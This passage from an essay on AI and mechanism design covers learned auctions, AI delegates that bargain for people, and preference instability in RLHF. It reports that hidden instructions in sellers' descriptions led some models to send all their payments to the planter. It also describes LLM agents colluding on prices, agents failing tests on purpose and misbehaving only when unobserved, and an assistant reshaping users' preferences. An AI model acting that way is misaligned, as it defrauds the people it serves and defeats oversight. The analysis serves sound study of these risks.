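The systems above combine people's preferences by a rule that a person chose, but in automated mechanism design, a computer searches for the rule. This is attractive for problems economists have not solved, such as how to earn the most from selling several different items at once. Roger Myerson found the best auction for a single item in 1981, but the best rules for several items can require long menus and complicated lotteries.

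An and Du describe the most common approach. One neural network takes in the bids and decides who gets what, and another decides what each bidder pays. The designer draws sample bidders from data and adjusts the networks to raise revenue. To discourage rules that reward lying, training subtracts a penalty for regret, which is the most that a bidder could gain by misreporting. In the notation used for strategyproofness, with payments counted in u, the regret of a bidder with true preferences t is

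the largest value of u(f(r, R), t) − u(f(t, R), t) over all reports r.

In each round of training, the computer first searches for the most profitable lie by changing a bidder's report a little at a time in whatever direction raises that bidder's utility. It then adjusts the auction to earn more revenue and make the lies it found less profitable. Where economists already know the best auction, these networks come close to it, and in some other cases they earn more than standard auctions.

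The size of the penalty affects how honest the resulting auction is. Suppose one auction earns 60 dollars and bidders gain nothing by lying, while another earns 64 but lets a bidder gain a dollar by lying. If the penalty is two points per dollar of regret (the gain from lying), the second auction scores 62 and beats the first, which scores 60. If the penalty is ten points, the second scores 54 and loses. An and Du also describe methods in which the designer instead sets how much regret to accept.

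### Why low measured regret is not a proof

A computer search may show no gain from lying only because it failed to find the best lie. Suppose a bidder values an item at 80 dollars. The learned auction sells it for 50 dollars if they report anything above 50, except that a quirk of the network lowers the price to 35 for reports between 62 and 64. The search starts at the honest report of 80, finds that small changes don't affect the price, and stops. It measures a regret of zero, but the bidder could gain 15 dollars by reporting 63. Restarting the search from every multiple of ten would also miss this lie.

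Average regret can also be low even when a few bidders could gain a lot by lying. If one bidder in a hundred can gain 15 dollars and the others nothing, average regret is 15 cents. The bidders who stand to gain have the most reason to look for the lie, and once they find it they may tell others.

Checking every case quickly becomes impractical. With two bidders, two items and whole-dollar values from 0 to 100, each bidder has 10,201 possible reports. That makes about 104 million pairs of honest reports and roughly 2 trillion possible lies to test. Real values needn't be whole numbers, and real auctions may have many more items.

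An and Du describe two ways to get stronger guarantees. One is to use tools that examine a trained network and prove a limit on the gain from lying, though so far these work only in restricted settings. The other is to design the network so that lying never helps. With a single buyer, for instance, the network can learn a menu of items and prices, and the computer then gives the buyer whichever option is best according to their report. The report doesn't change the menu, so lying can't get the buyer a better option. The drawback is that the designer can consider only rules of this form, which may exclude the most profitable one when there are several bidders.

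### Democratic AI

Most groups want a rule that their members consider fair, which is harder to measure than revenue. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) is an early case of an AI learning such a rule from people's votes. Groups of four played an online investment game. Each player received some money, often a different amount from the others, and chose how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew, and a rule divided it among the players.

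The researchers first trained simulated players to imitate real ones. They then had a learning algorithm search for the way of dividing the fund that these simulated players would vote for. New human players tried the AI's rule and one designed by people, and a majority voted for the AI's. It rewarded players largely for the share of their own money they contributed, which helped those who had started with little, and it gave little to those who contributed hardly anything.

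The final vote offered only two rules, so players had no reason to vote against the one they preferred. The new players could also respond to the AI's rule in their own interest, so this was a better test than simulation alone. But the game was short, and the computer had the correct figure for each player's money.

A rule that pays players in proportion to the share of their own money they contribute gives them a reason to understate their wealth. Suppose one player has 10 coins and the other three have 4 each. The rich player contributes 5 coins and the others contribute everything, and the fund of 17 coins grows to 27.2. Under this rule, the rich player gets 3.9 coins. If that player could claim to own only 5 coins, they would appear to have contributed everything and would get 6.8. A government that used such a rule would need reliable records of people's wealth.

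Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) followed this with a game about a shared resource, in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*. An AI decided how much to give each player, who could then return some of it to keep the resource going. It learned to give more when the resource was plentiful and to temporarily cut off players who returned too little. The researchers studied what it had learned and wrote a simpler, explainable rule, which players liked better. An explainable rule also makes it easier for people to see whether honesty is in their interest and, if it isn't, how to cheat.

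### Proofs or data

An and Du say that the universal guarantees in traditional proofs can be both too pessimistic, because they exclude rules that would work well on realistic data, and too optimistic, because rules derived this way can fail badly when circumstances change or people adapt.

I find the first criticism more convincing. A random dictatorship can miss a compromise that everyone would have liked, and an operator who sees from its data that such compromises are common has good reason to look for a better rule. The second criticism holds only when a proof's assumptions fail. Vickrey's auction, for example, can fail if bidders collude, but not just because they become cleverer.

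Learned rules are more vulnerable to adaptation, and An and Du themselves describe their incentive properties as "learned—but fragile". The training data usually describe how people behaved before the rule existed. Suppose the office operator collects years of honest reports of how strict staff want the setting to be, and trains an algorithm to choose the setting with the smallest total squared distance from them. The algorithm will learn to take the average, which fits those data perfectly. Once the staff realise this, they will report 0 and 10, and retraining won't help because the algorithm will treat these reports as their real ideals.

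The operator could instead let the algorithm learn only part of the rule, such as the fixed numbers in one of Moulin's median rules. The algorithm could choose those numbers from past data, for example to suit an office where most people have wanted a cautious assistant. Whatever numbers it chose, no one with single-peaked preferences could gain by lying about their current ideal. But the data would have to come from people the result won't affect, or from a time before people knew how the operator would use it. Otherwise, staff could misreport their ideals this year to get more favourable numbers next year.

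## What changes when AI agents report and bargain for people?

AI systems now take part in mechanisms as well as designing them, a change Novikov dates to 2023. A person tells an AI agent, called an AI delegate, what they want. The delegate then acts on that person's behalf, either by reporting or bidding in a mechanism or by negotiating with other people's delegates.

A person's true preference can be lost either when they tell their delegate what they want or when the delegate reports to the operator. Suppose the five people who share an office assistant each send a delegate to report their ideal strictness, and the operator uses the average. If the person whose ideal is 7 has a delegate that works out which report serves them best, they can safely tell it the truth, and it will report 10. If the delegate simply passes on what it hears, the person does better by telling it 10. The operator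 receives the same false report either way. The first kind of delegate plays the role of the computer in the proof of the revelation principle, which strategizes for people so that they can be honest with it.

Under a strategyproof rule, neither the person nor a loyal delegate has a reason to lie, but the delegate can still be wrong about what the person wants. Suppose a delegate in Vickrey's auction bids 80 dollars for an hour of the assistant's time, believing that is what the hour is worth to a person who actually values it at 50. If the next-highest bid is 60, the person pays 60 dollars and ends up 10 dollars worse off, even though the delegate bid honestly and the auction worked as designed.

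### Answering questions for people

The main argument for delegates is that many people can't report complicated preferences on their own. Some business schools allocate course places with Course Match, a system in which students enter a value for each course and adjustments for pairs that go well or badly together. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that students in an earlier laboratory experiment made little use of these adjustments and sometimes seemed to make outright errors.

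Each student can add a description of their preferences in ordinary language. A language model then uses the description to answer roughly 300 questions about which of two schedules the student would prefer. A neural network learns from the answers how much the student values each possible schedule.

The test used simulated students with known numerical preferences, which a second language model turned into descriptions. The delegate picked the right schedule 72 per cent of the time when instructed to reason step by step, and 60 per cent otherwise. With step-by-step reasoning, it got students schedules worth 19.3 per cent more on average than their Course Match entries alone would have, although about a quarter of students did worse. Putting 20 questions directly to students in the simulation raised the value by 14.2 per cent.

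Many unreliable answers can be more useful than a few reliable ones because independent errors tend to cancel. Soumalias and colleagues also simulated delegates whose errors were independent. Delegates that were 70 per cent accurate raised the value of students' schedules by 26.5 per cent. At 60 per cent accuracy the gain was only 4.3 per cent, and at 55 per cent the value fell by 14 per cent. The language model did worse than the simulated delegate of similar accuracy. This may be partly chance, but a model that misinterprets a description is also likely to repeat the mistake in many answers.

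The experiment didn't test whether students would report their preferences honestly. Every course had unlimited places, so students didn't compete and had no reason to exaggerate. In a real allocation they do compete, and Course Match satisfies only a relaxed version of strategyproofness.

Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, tested delegates in auctions of six items, such as scooters and bicycles, where a bidder might want any of 63 combinations. The auctioneer proposes an allocation with prices, and the delegates of dissatisfied bidders supply more information until everyone is satisfied. A standard method needed about ten exchanges with each bidder to reach 75 per cent of the highest possible total value. A language model that also estimated the values of combinations it hadn't asked about needed four exchanges, or two if it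 began with an open question in ordinary language.

These delegates deliberately underreport values to avoid overpaying. They multiply each estimate by 0.75, so an estimate of 40 dollars becomes a bid of 30. If a delegate did this in Vickrey's auction and the highest rival bid was 35, it would lose the auction. That would save a bidder whose true value was 32 from a 3-dollar loss, but a bidder whose true value was 40 would miss a gain of 5 dollars.

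Huang and colleagues assume that bidders tell their delegates the truth. They suggest that free text may discourage manipulation because a profitable lie is hard to define in ordinary language. I am less sure, because the same vagueness makes lies hard to rule out. For example, a student who dislikes morning classes can call them "impossible" without stating a false number.

The same language model played both the delegates and the 27 simulated bidders, which may have made the bidders easier for the delegates to understand than real people. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), company employees chatted with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for about five minutes about what they like to read, and delegates then traded books for them. Each employee also ranked ten books, and the delegate's ranking agreed with theirs on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Anthropic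 found that the market fell short mainly because the delegates knew too little about the people they represented, rather than because they traded badly.

### Bargaining between delegates

An earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), tested whether a better model gets its owner a better price. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each person's delegate had a budget of 100 dollars. The delegates posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. In the version of the market where people actually exchanged the goods, the delegates made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars.

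Anthropic ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, rather than Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time. For the same item, Opus sellers got 2.68 dollars more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid 2.45 dollars less than Haiku buyers. These differences are large relative to the median price of 12 dollars. The same buyer paid 65 dollars for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and 38 dollars when Haiku did.

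People with the weaker delegate, Haiku, mostly didn't notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, the average ratings were 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku.

Telling a delegate to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Sellers who did so got about 6 dollars more per item, but almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Exaggerating to one's own delegate may therefore work better than telling it to be tough, though we can't tell whether these sellers exaggerated or really valued their belongings more.

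Prices alone aren't enough to judge how well delegates serve people. Suppose a seller wants at least 30 dollars for a bike and a buyer would pay up to 70. Any price in between divides a gain of 40 dollars between them, and they lose all of it if their delegates fail to agree. If the buyer's delegate pays 75, the buyer is worse off than with no deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) separates such cases in supply-chain negotiations by comparing language models with a theoretical equilibrium, in which each side bargains as well as it can with the information it has.

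A marketplace can remove the advantage of having a better negotiator by fixing the price before it hears from either side. If the price is 50, each delegate does best by accepting whenever the deal benefits its person, and Haiku can do that as well as Opus. But a seller who needs at least 55 will refuse to sell to a buyer who would have paid 70, so the marketplace misses some trades that would benefit both sides.

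### Delegates that choose badly

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market where delegates bargained with strangers rather than colleagues. In the larger version, 100 delegates shopped on customers' behalf among 300 businesses, each with its own delegate. A customer might want particular dishes at a restaurant with live music, and an order that missed any requirement was worth nothing to them. The customers' delegates searched for businesses, asked questions, received offers and paid.

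When the search supplied the three businesses that best matched each request, delegates running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility for customers. With a more realistic search, returning 100 businesses rather than three reduced total utility by 4 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 and 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting, so its result may understate its ability. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

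The delegates also favoured whichever offer arrived first, accepting it 60 to 100 per cent of the time. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors; it chose the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent. This does no harm if the offers are equally good, but once businesses learn of it, they gain more by replying quickly than by lowering their prices. A marketplace could remove the reward for speed by holding all offers until a deadline and delivering them together in random order.

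Some businesses put invented reviews, false awards or hidden instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these, but hidden instructions often made GPT-4o and two smaller models send all their payments to the business that planted them. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may resist better.

### When lying takes no effort

Some rules work only because few people bother to game them. When an operator averages thousands of reports, each person gains so little by exaggerating that few would spend a minute on it. Delegates could exaggerate for everyone with almost no effort, and the small lies would add up. A labeler's delegate could also work out which rival output to rank dishonestly low under the Borda count, or read a long technical description of the training method to find the method's weaknesses.

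No experiment appears to have tested whether delegates exaggerate more skilfully than people do. Aggressive bargaining didn't help in Project Deal, which gives some reason to doubt that they do. But working out the best false report to give an averaging rule takes only simple arithmetic, which is much easier than out-negotiating another delegate.

If a rule rewards lying, a company whose delegates always report honestly gives each customer a reason to switch to a competitor whose delegates lie. A strategyproof rule removes that incentive, so it becomes more valuable as delegates become more common.

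Delegates also weaken the protection that a large population provides, because it depends on independent reports. Thousands of delegates running on the same model may make the same mistakes and arrive at the same false reports. People who collude to manipulate VCG payments usually have to agree on their false reports beforehand, but these delegates could coordinate without communicating.

Companies can also use delegates to set prices. Bansal and colleagues cite *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, among earlier studies in which pairs of agents colluded. Delegates can keep prices above the competitive level even if their only instruction is to maximise profit. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them 6 dollars, and 100 customers a day buy from whichever is cheaper. If both charge 10 dollars, they split the customers and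 each earn 200 dollars a day. A shop that cuts its price to 9 earns 300 dollars on the first day, but if the other shop matches the cut the next day, both earn 150 dollars a day from then on. After four days, the shop that cut its price has earned less in total than if it had kept charging 10. A delegate that has learned to expect matching cuts will therefore keep the price at 10.

### Delegates with goals of their own

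The delegates discussed so far try to serve someone, even if they do it badly. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) consider AI agents whose goals, abilities and knowledge are all unknown to the designer. Their theory doesn't require AI systems to have desires, since an agent's "preferences" can just describe consistent behaviour.

In this model, the agent first reports its type, meaning its goals, the actions it can take and the information it can obtain. The report might be an interview answer or a test result. The mechanism then recommends a plan and sets a reward for each action. Finally, the agent privately learns something about the situation and acts. The reward might be a score used in further training, so unlike an auction payment, it need not cost anyone money. An infinitely negative reward represents an action the designer has blocked.

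In an auction, bidders have nothing left to do after they report, so the mechanism only has to make honesty their best choice. An AI agent still has to act after it reports, and it could report honestly and then ignore the mechanism's recommendation. The mechanism therefore has to secure both honesty and obedience. Discouraging lying and disobedience separately isn't enough, because an agent might still gain by doing both.

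Suppose an office uses a delegate to buy supplies. Limited delegates can only order from a catalogue. Capable delegates can also search for bargains and sign long contracts, and some of them favour a particular supplier. A delegate that favours the supplier gains 5 from signing a contract with it and nothing from the other actions. If a delegate reports that it is capable, the office recommends searching for bargains, rewards this with 4, and imposes a penalty of 10 for signing a contract. If it reports that it is limited, the office recommends ordering from the catalogue, rewards this with 3, and sets no penalty for signing a contract because it thinks the delegate can't sign one. The table shows the total payoff to the capable delegate that favours the supplier.

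| | Follows the recommendation | Signs the contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports that it is capable | 4 | −5 |
| Reports that it is limited | 3 | 5 |

Lying alone lowers this delegate's payoff from 4 to 3, and disobeying alone lowers it to −5, but doing both raises it to 5. Bergemann and colleagues call this a double deviation. The office can prevent it by applying the penalty for signing a contract whichever report the delegate makes.

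### Why agents can hide abilities but not fake them

The office could also raise the reward for searching from 4 to 6. In an ordinary mechanism, this might lead limited delegates to claim that they were capable. Here the office can test a delegate before accepting the claim. Only a capable delegate can pass the test, though it could also fail on purpose.

The model lists the types that each agent can claim to be. In the simplest version, an agent can pose as any other agent that has no actions it lacks and no better information. The designer has no similar protection against lies about goals, because an agent that favours one supplier can claim to favour none.

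Real tests are less reliable than this. A limited delegate might pass because the test questions appeared in its training data, or because it secretly sent them to a stronger model. The designer would also have to deter false claims of ability.

In the AI-agent version of the revelation principle, the agent honestly reports its type, receives a plan it can carry out, and does best by following that plan. The proof again puts a computer in front of the old mechanism, but the computer now also returns a plan for responding to anything the agent might learn.

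This works only if an agent that can pose as another could also have sent the other's messages in the old mechanism. Otherwise, the new mechanism would give the agent a new way to lie, and the old equilibrium would be no evidence that this lie is unprofitable. The proof also requires that if agent A can pose as B, and B can pose as C, then A can pose as C.

The designer therefore has fewer lies to prevent than in the standard case, but must prevent every combination of a lie and an action that might follow it. The theory also assumes that agents act as if they anticipate how their reports will affect their rewards. Bergemann and colleagues point out that this does not require understanding. If training removes agents it catches misbehaving, those that misbehave only when nobody is checking will survive.

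### What rewards can't achieve

Sometimes no rewards can make an agent obey, even if the designer knows its goals. Suppose the delegate privately learns whether a supplier's price is low or high, and the office wants it to buy when the price is low and wait when it is high. The office can see what the delegate does but not the price, so it can attach one reward to buying and another to waiting. Let U(x, s) be the delegate's own expected utility from action x after it learns s, before any reward. Suitable rewards exist only if

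U(buy, low) + U(wait, high) ≥ U(wait, low) + U(buy, high).

Each side of the condition includes buying once and waiting once, so rewards for these actions add the same amount to both sides and can't change which is larger. Suppose the delegate gets 2 from buying at either price, 3 from waiting when the price is low, and 4 from waiting when it is high. The left side is 2 + 4 = 6 and the right side is 3 + 2 = 5, so the condition holds. An extra reward of 1.5 for buying raises the delegate's payoff from buying to 3.5, so it obeys in both cases, buying when the price is low and waiting when it is high.

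Now suppose the delegate earns a commission from the supplier, so that when the price is high it gets 4 from buying and 1 from waiting. The left side is now 3 and the right side is 7. No pair of rewards can make the delegate obey at both prices, because it will buy at a low price only if the reward for buying exceeds the reward for waiting by at least 1, and it will wait at a high price only if the reward for waiting exceeds the reward for buying by at least 3.

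Bergemann and colleagues prove a version of this condition for any number of actions and signals, and a similar condition for honesty across reports. Both conditions concern rewards that depend only on the agent's report and action. If the office could learn the price afterwards, it could reward the delegate for buying at low prices and penalise it for buying at high ones.

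## Where does the approach fail even when its theorems hold?

A strategyproof rule gives people no reason to misreport their preferences, but some of them do it anyway. The clearest evidence comes from American medical students, who rank hospital training programmes and are matched to them by a version of deferred acceptance. Each applicant first applies to the programme at the top of their list. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best and rejects the rest, who apply to the next programme on their lists. A programme can later drop an applicant it has kept if one it prefers applies. Ranking a programme that is unlikely to accept them first doesn't hurt an applicant's chances elsewhere, because if they are rejected, they compete for their second choice on the same terms as if they had ranked that choice first.

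*An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match* (Rees-Jones and Skowronek, 2018) tested 1,714 of these students shortly after the deadline for submitting their real rankings. Each student ranked five imaginary programmes that paid different amounts in gift cards, up to 50 dollars. The programmes chose students partly by a test score that the researchers had assigned at random. Under these rules a student does best by ranking the programmes in order of payment, yet 23.3 per cent did not. Most of them put programmes in the wrong order, and others left some out. Those who misreported earned 18.20 dollars on average, compared with 22.80 for everyone else. Part of that gap is due to the assigned scores, because students with low scores both earned less and misreported more often.

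These students were unusually well trained, and they had just used the same mechanism to settle their careers. Labelers can expect far less explanation of how a developer combines their answers. The mistakes also weaken a main argument for strategyproof rules, that they stop savvy people from gaining at the expense of naive ones. In the experiment, misreporting was related to students' scores on a reasoning test, so some people may still lose out because they find the rule hard to understand.

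Real applicants make similar choices. Almost anyone would prefer a university place with a scholarship to the same place without one. Yet studies of admissions in Israel, Hungary and Australia found applicants giving up free tuition or stipends that carried no conditions, according to *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022). The paper attributes this to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. Someone who expects to be refused a scholarship may leave it off the list to avoid the disappointment. If so, the choice may not be a mistake. Rees-Jones and Skowronek accept that deferred acceptance isn't strategyproof for people who care about disappointment as well as their placement.

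### Making honesty easier to see

A designer can look for rules that let people see with less reasoning that honesty is best. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, calls a strategy obviously dominant if, at any point where a person might first depart from it, the worst possible result of following it is at least as good as the best possible result of departing. A mechanism is obviously strategyproof if everyone has such a strategy.

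Suppose an hour of the shared assistant's time is worth 6 dollars to someone in Vickrey's sealed-bid auction. The worst outcome of bidding 6 is losing and gaining nothing, while the best outcome of bidding 8 is getting the hour free because nobody else wants it. Bidding 8 never does better than bidding 6 against the same rival bids, but to see this the bidder has to compare the two separately for each possible set of rival bids.

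In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. If an item is worth 6 dollars to a bidder and the price is now 3, the bidder gains nothing by leaving and can't lose money by staying in until the price reaches 6. After that, staying in can only lead to a loss, so the bidder can decide when to leave without thinking about the rivals.

Laboratory experiments since 1987 have found that people follow their dominant strategy substantially more often in ascending auctions than in sealed-bid ones. It is less clear whether Li's theory explains this. *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions* discusses an experiment in which Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch repeated Li's comparison and added three formats in between. The theory predicts that people will do better when they can decide during the auction whether to stay in, but letting them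 do so had no significant effect. Showing people a rising price after they had submitted sealed bids helped more, as did telling them when rivals dropped out. The paper concludes that people's learning depends largely on how feedback is presented. An operator might therefore keep reports sealed and show participants afterwards what they would have got by reporting differently.

Requiring obvious strategyproofness would also rule out many mechanisms. Rees-Jones and Skowronek point out that no stable matching rule has the property. A match is stable if no applicant and programme would both prefer each other to what they got. Li found that when each person either gets something or doesn't, the only mechanisms with the property are "personal-clock auctions", hybrids of ascending auctions and descending-price procurement auctions. Li (2019) later corrected a corner case of this result in *Online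 Appendix for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*.

Even a majority vote between two versions of a model fails the test. Suppose there are three voters and the first prefers version A. That person might vote for A and get B, or vote for B and get A, depending on the other two. No order of voting avoids this. Most people still seem to cope with majority votes, so the test is probably stricter than an operator needs. A random dictatorship passes it if the operator draws one person first and then asks only that person.

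### Preferences that don't hold still

The definition of strategyproofness compares outcomes by a person's true preferences, t, and treats t as fixed. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues tested this assumption in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024). In up to ten sessions over two weeks, people chose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and they saw some pairs more than once. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in one study and 52 in another. Individuals gave the same answer about 99 per cent of the time when nearly everyone agreed about a pair, but departed from their usual answer 10 to 18 per cent of the time on controversial pairs.

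People don't seem to change their answers out of haste. In the larger study, they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and they changed their minds most often when their other choices suggested they valued the two patients almost equally.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of the same kind, followed 404 people through at least three sessions and found that answers changed 6 to 20 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained models to predict each person's choices. For one type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher among the least stable people than among the most stable, and for the least stable it tended to grow with time since training. Some participants relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics in later sessions. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered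 to them. A developer would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow those that reflect what people care about, but can't tell them apart from people's choices alone.

Comparisons of chatbot responses may be even less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time.

A defender of reward modelling can reply that this inconsistency is ordinary noise. A labeler with a fixed preference who picks the preferred response 80 per cent of the time will give the same answer both times in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of repeated comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model already allows for such noise. On that view, the labeler has true preferences, and more comparisons will reveal them.

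The reply works only if the probabilities stay the same when the question changes in ways that shouldn't matter. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives examples where they don't. One rater scored the harmfulness of a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 out of 100, then gave 0 to a reworded version of much the same request. Another scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attribute such ratings partly to people answering without having an opinion, and partly to people forming one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

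They also sorted 44 repeated ratings that had moved by at least 15 points, and judged that 25 reflected no real preference. But they chose only inconsistent ratings, so the figure doesn't show how often ratings in general reflect no real preference.

Discarding inconsistent raters changes whose views count. In one of the datasets, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of requests. The filter would give stricter people more influence, and the researchers leave open whether it would produce a better reward model. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether a developer could abuse corrections for human error to remove feedback it finds inconvenient.

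The office example shows what strategyproofness means when t changes. The operator sets strictness to the median of five people's ideals, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, which is 4. Suppose the operator asks on a Monday, when the assistant has just deleted a file belonging to the person at 4, who now sincerely wants 8. The median rises to 7. By Friday this person wants 4 again, but the setting is still 7. Honestly reporting 8 was their best strategy given Monday's preferences, but by Friday's preferences they would have done better to report 4. The proof is correct for either day, but it doesn't establish which day's preferences should count. The operator could ask several times or give people a week to reflect, but either choice involves deciding which of a person's preferences to serve.

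### Systems that change what people want

An AI system can also change the preferences of the people it serves. Micah Carroll and colleagues modelled this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They showed that training methods that treat preferences as fixed can reward a system for influencing its users in ways they may not want.

Suppose the developer trains the office assistant to bring the setting as close as possible to what people say they want. With their present ideals, the best setting is 4, where the distances sum to 11. But the assistant could change those ideals. If it makes every confirmation request tedious for staff who like a strict setting, and makes conspicuous small errors for those who like a lax one, all five may come to want 4. They would report this honestly, and the measured distance would fall to zero. A strategyproof rule does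 not prevent this kind of influence, because it only ensures that people cannot gain by misreporting what they want.

Judging the assistant by what people wanted before they met it would penalize it for teaching them something useful as well as for manipulating them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and found that each either permitted some undesirable influence or was too cautious to be useful. They suggest that limiting how far ahead a system plans can help somewhat, since a system usually benefits from changing someone's mind only after some time.

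### One person with many names

The standard theorems assume a fixed list of participants, each of whom reports once. Strategyproofness compares one possible report with another from the same person, so it doesn't cover someone who submits several reports under different accounts. Conitzer and colleagues call a rule false-name-proof if nobody gains by taking part through several accounts. They note that this property matters for votes over the internet but not for a meeting where people raise their hands.

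Participants can use false names to manipulate rules that are otherwise very hard to game. In a random dictatorship with ten people, one person who registers ten extra names raises their chance of deciding the outcome from 10 per cent to 55 per cent.

Voting rules that resist false names have to ignore most of the information in people's ballots. When a rule chooses between two versions of a model and treats both alike, an extra ballot must not help the version it supports, or people will register twice, and must not hurt it, or people will stay home. So once each version has at least one supporter, further ballots can't change the odds, and the rule has to choose by coin toss even if a thousand people want one version and one person wants the other.

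Most operators will therefore prefer to check who people are, but this creates other problems. With two extra names, the person whose ideal is 7 can move the median from 4 to 7. If each step is worth 5 dollars to them, they gain 15 dollars. A check that costs 6 dollars a name won't stop them, because two names cost only 12 dollars. A check that costs 8 dollars a name would, but every honest participant would have to pay it too, and anyone for whom influencing the setting was worth less than 8 dollars would stay away. A company with a commercial interest in the result could afford far more. Checks based on official documents exclude people who don't have them and attach names to opinions that some people will express only anonymously.

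An operator can avoid some of this by choosing the participants instead of letting them volunteer. An office can invite people from its payroll, and a government can draw a random sample from the electoral roll, as the organisers of some citizens' assemblies do. The operator of a public chatbot usually has no list of the people its system affects.

### Operators who break their own rules

A mechanism is credible if the operator can't gain by breaking its announced rule in a way that no participant would notice. Akbarpour and Li (2018), in *Credible Mechanisms*, ask why three auction formats have all survived. In a first-price auction, winners pay their own bids, so a winner who is charged anything else will notice. In Vickrey's auction, the seller can profit from a fake bid without anyone noticing. In an ascending auction, a seller who invents a rival bidder takes a risk, because the real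 bidder may leave before the invented one does.

The ascending auction makes it easier for bidders to see that honest bidding is best, and it also makes it harder for the operator to cheat. Li found more generally that a rule can be made obviously strategyproof exactly when an operator can carry it out under a particular form of partial commitment to the rule.

A trained model is much harder to check than an auction price. Suppose a company promises to train a chatbot by random dictatorship. The single model that Wojtowicz and colleagues derived matches a random dictatorship only on average over all the questions that users ask. If 75 per cent of the company's labelers prefer the first of two responses to some question, a random dictatorship asked that question a thousand times would give the first response about 750 times, give or take 30. An honestly trained model might give it only 600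 times, so an outsider who saw that result could not conclude that the company had cheated. To check the average, the outsider would need the labelers' choices and the mix of users' questions, and the company holds both.

Publishing every labeler's choices would let anyone repeat the company's calculation, but it would also expose the labelers and make collusion easier to enforce. An independent auditor with confidential access avoids both problems if the labelers trust the auditor.

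An auditor can confirm that a company followed its rule, but the company may have chosen a rule that serves itself. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how OpenAI selected labelers for InstructGPT, an early model trained by RLHF. OpenAI tended to turn down applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. It disclosed this and wrote that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences. Another company could select labelers in the same way and then apply a strategyproof rule to those it kept. Coyne warns of a kind of responsibility laundering, in which a developer presents its labelers as independent judges while keeping control of the result.

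### Payment and goodwill

Many people would report honestly without an incentive because they think they should, and payments might weaken that motive. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports the best-known example. When several day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late, lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents apparently came to see lateness as a service they could buy.

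The effect isn't universal. In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008), Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson offered some Swedish volunteers a small payment to take the health examination for new blood donors. Among women, the share who agreed fell from 52 to 30 per cent, but the payment had no significant effect among men. When volunteers could give the payment to charity instead, the drop disappeared.

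Neither experiment concerned reports of preferences, and a VCG payment, unlike a small flat fine, is large enough to remove any gain from lying. If the payments are exact, the operator doesn't need people's goodwill to keep them honest. Losing that goodwill is more dangerous when payments are only roughly right, as they are when training doesn't find the best model. A department that used to think exaggeration was unfair might then decide it was entitled to as much influence as it could afford. Operators also rely on people's goodwill to get them to do things the payment doesn't cover, such as taking part or reading a long response carefully. The Swedish result adds a reason to send the money to charity.

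### What honest reports leave undecided

Even if everyone is honest, knows what they want and trusts the operator, the operator still has to decide how to combine their answers. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three alternatives. Four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

- Under the Borda count, C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.
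- Under the single transferable vote, C goes out first and A beats B by 12 to 11.
- If the operator compares the alternatives in pairs, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A method called Ranked Pairs ignores the narrowest of these victories, A's over B, and B wins.

None of these rules is strategyproof. An operator who requires strategyproofness could use a random dictatorship, which would choose A, B or C with probabilities 8/23, 9/23 and 6/23 respectively. But its strategyproofness is not evidence that it treats these voters more fairly than the other rules do.

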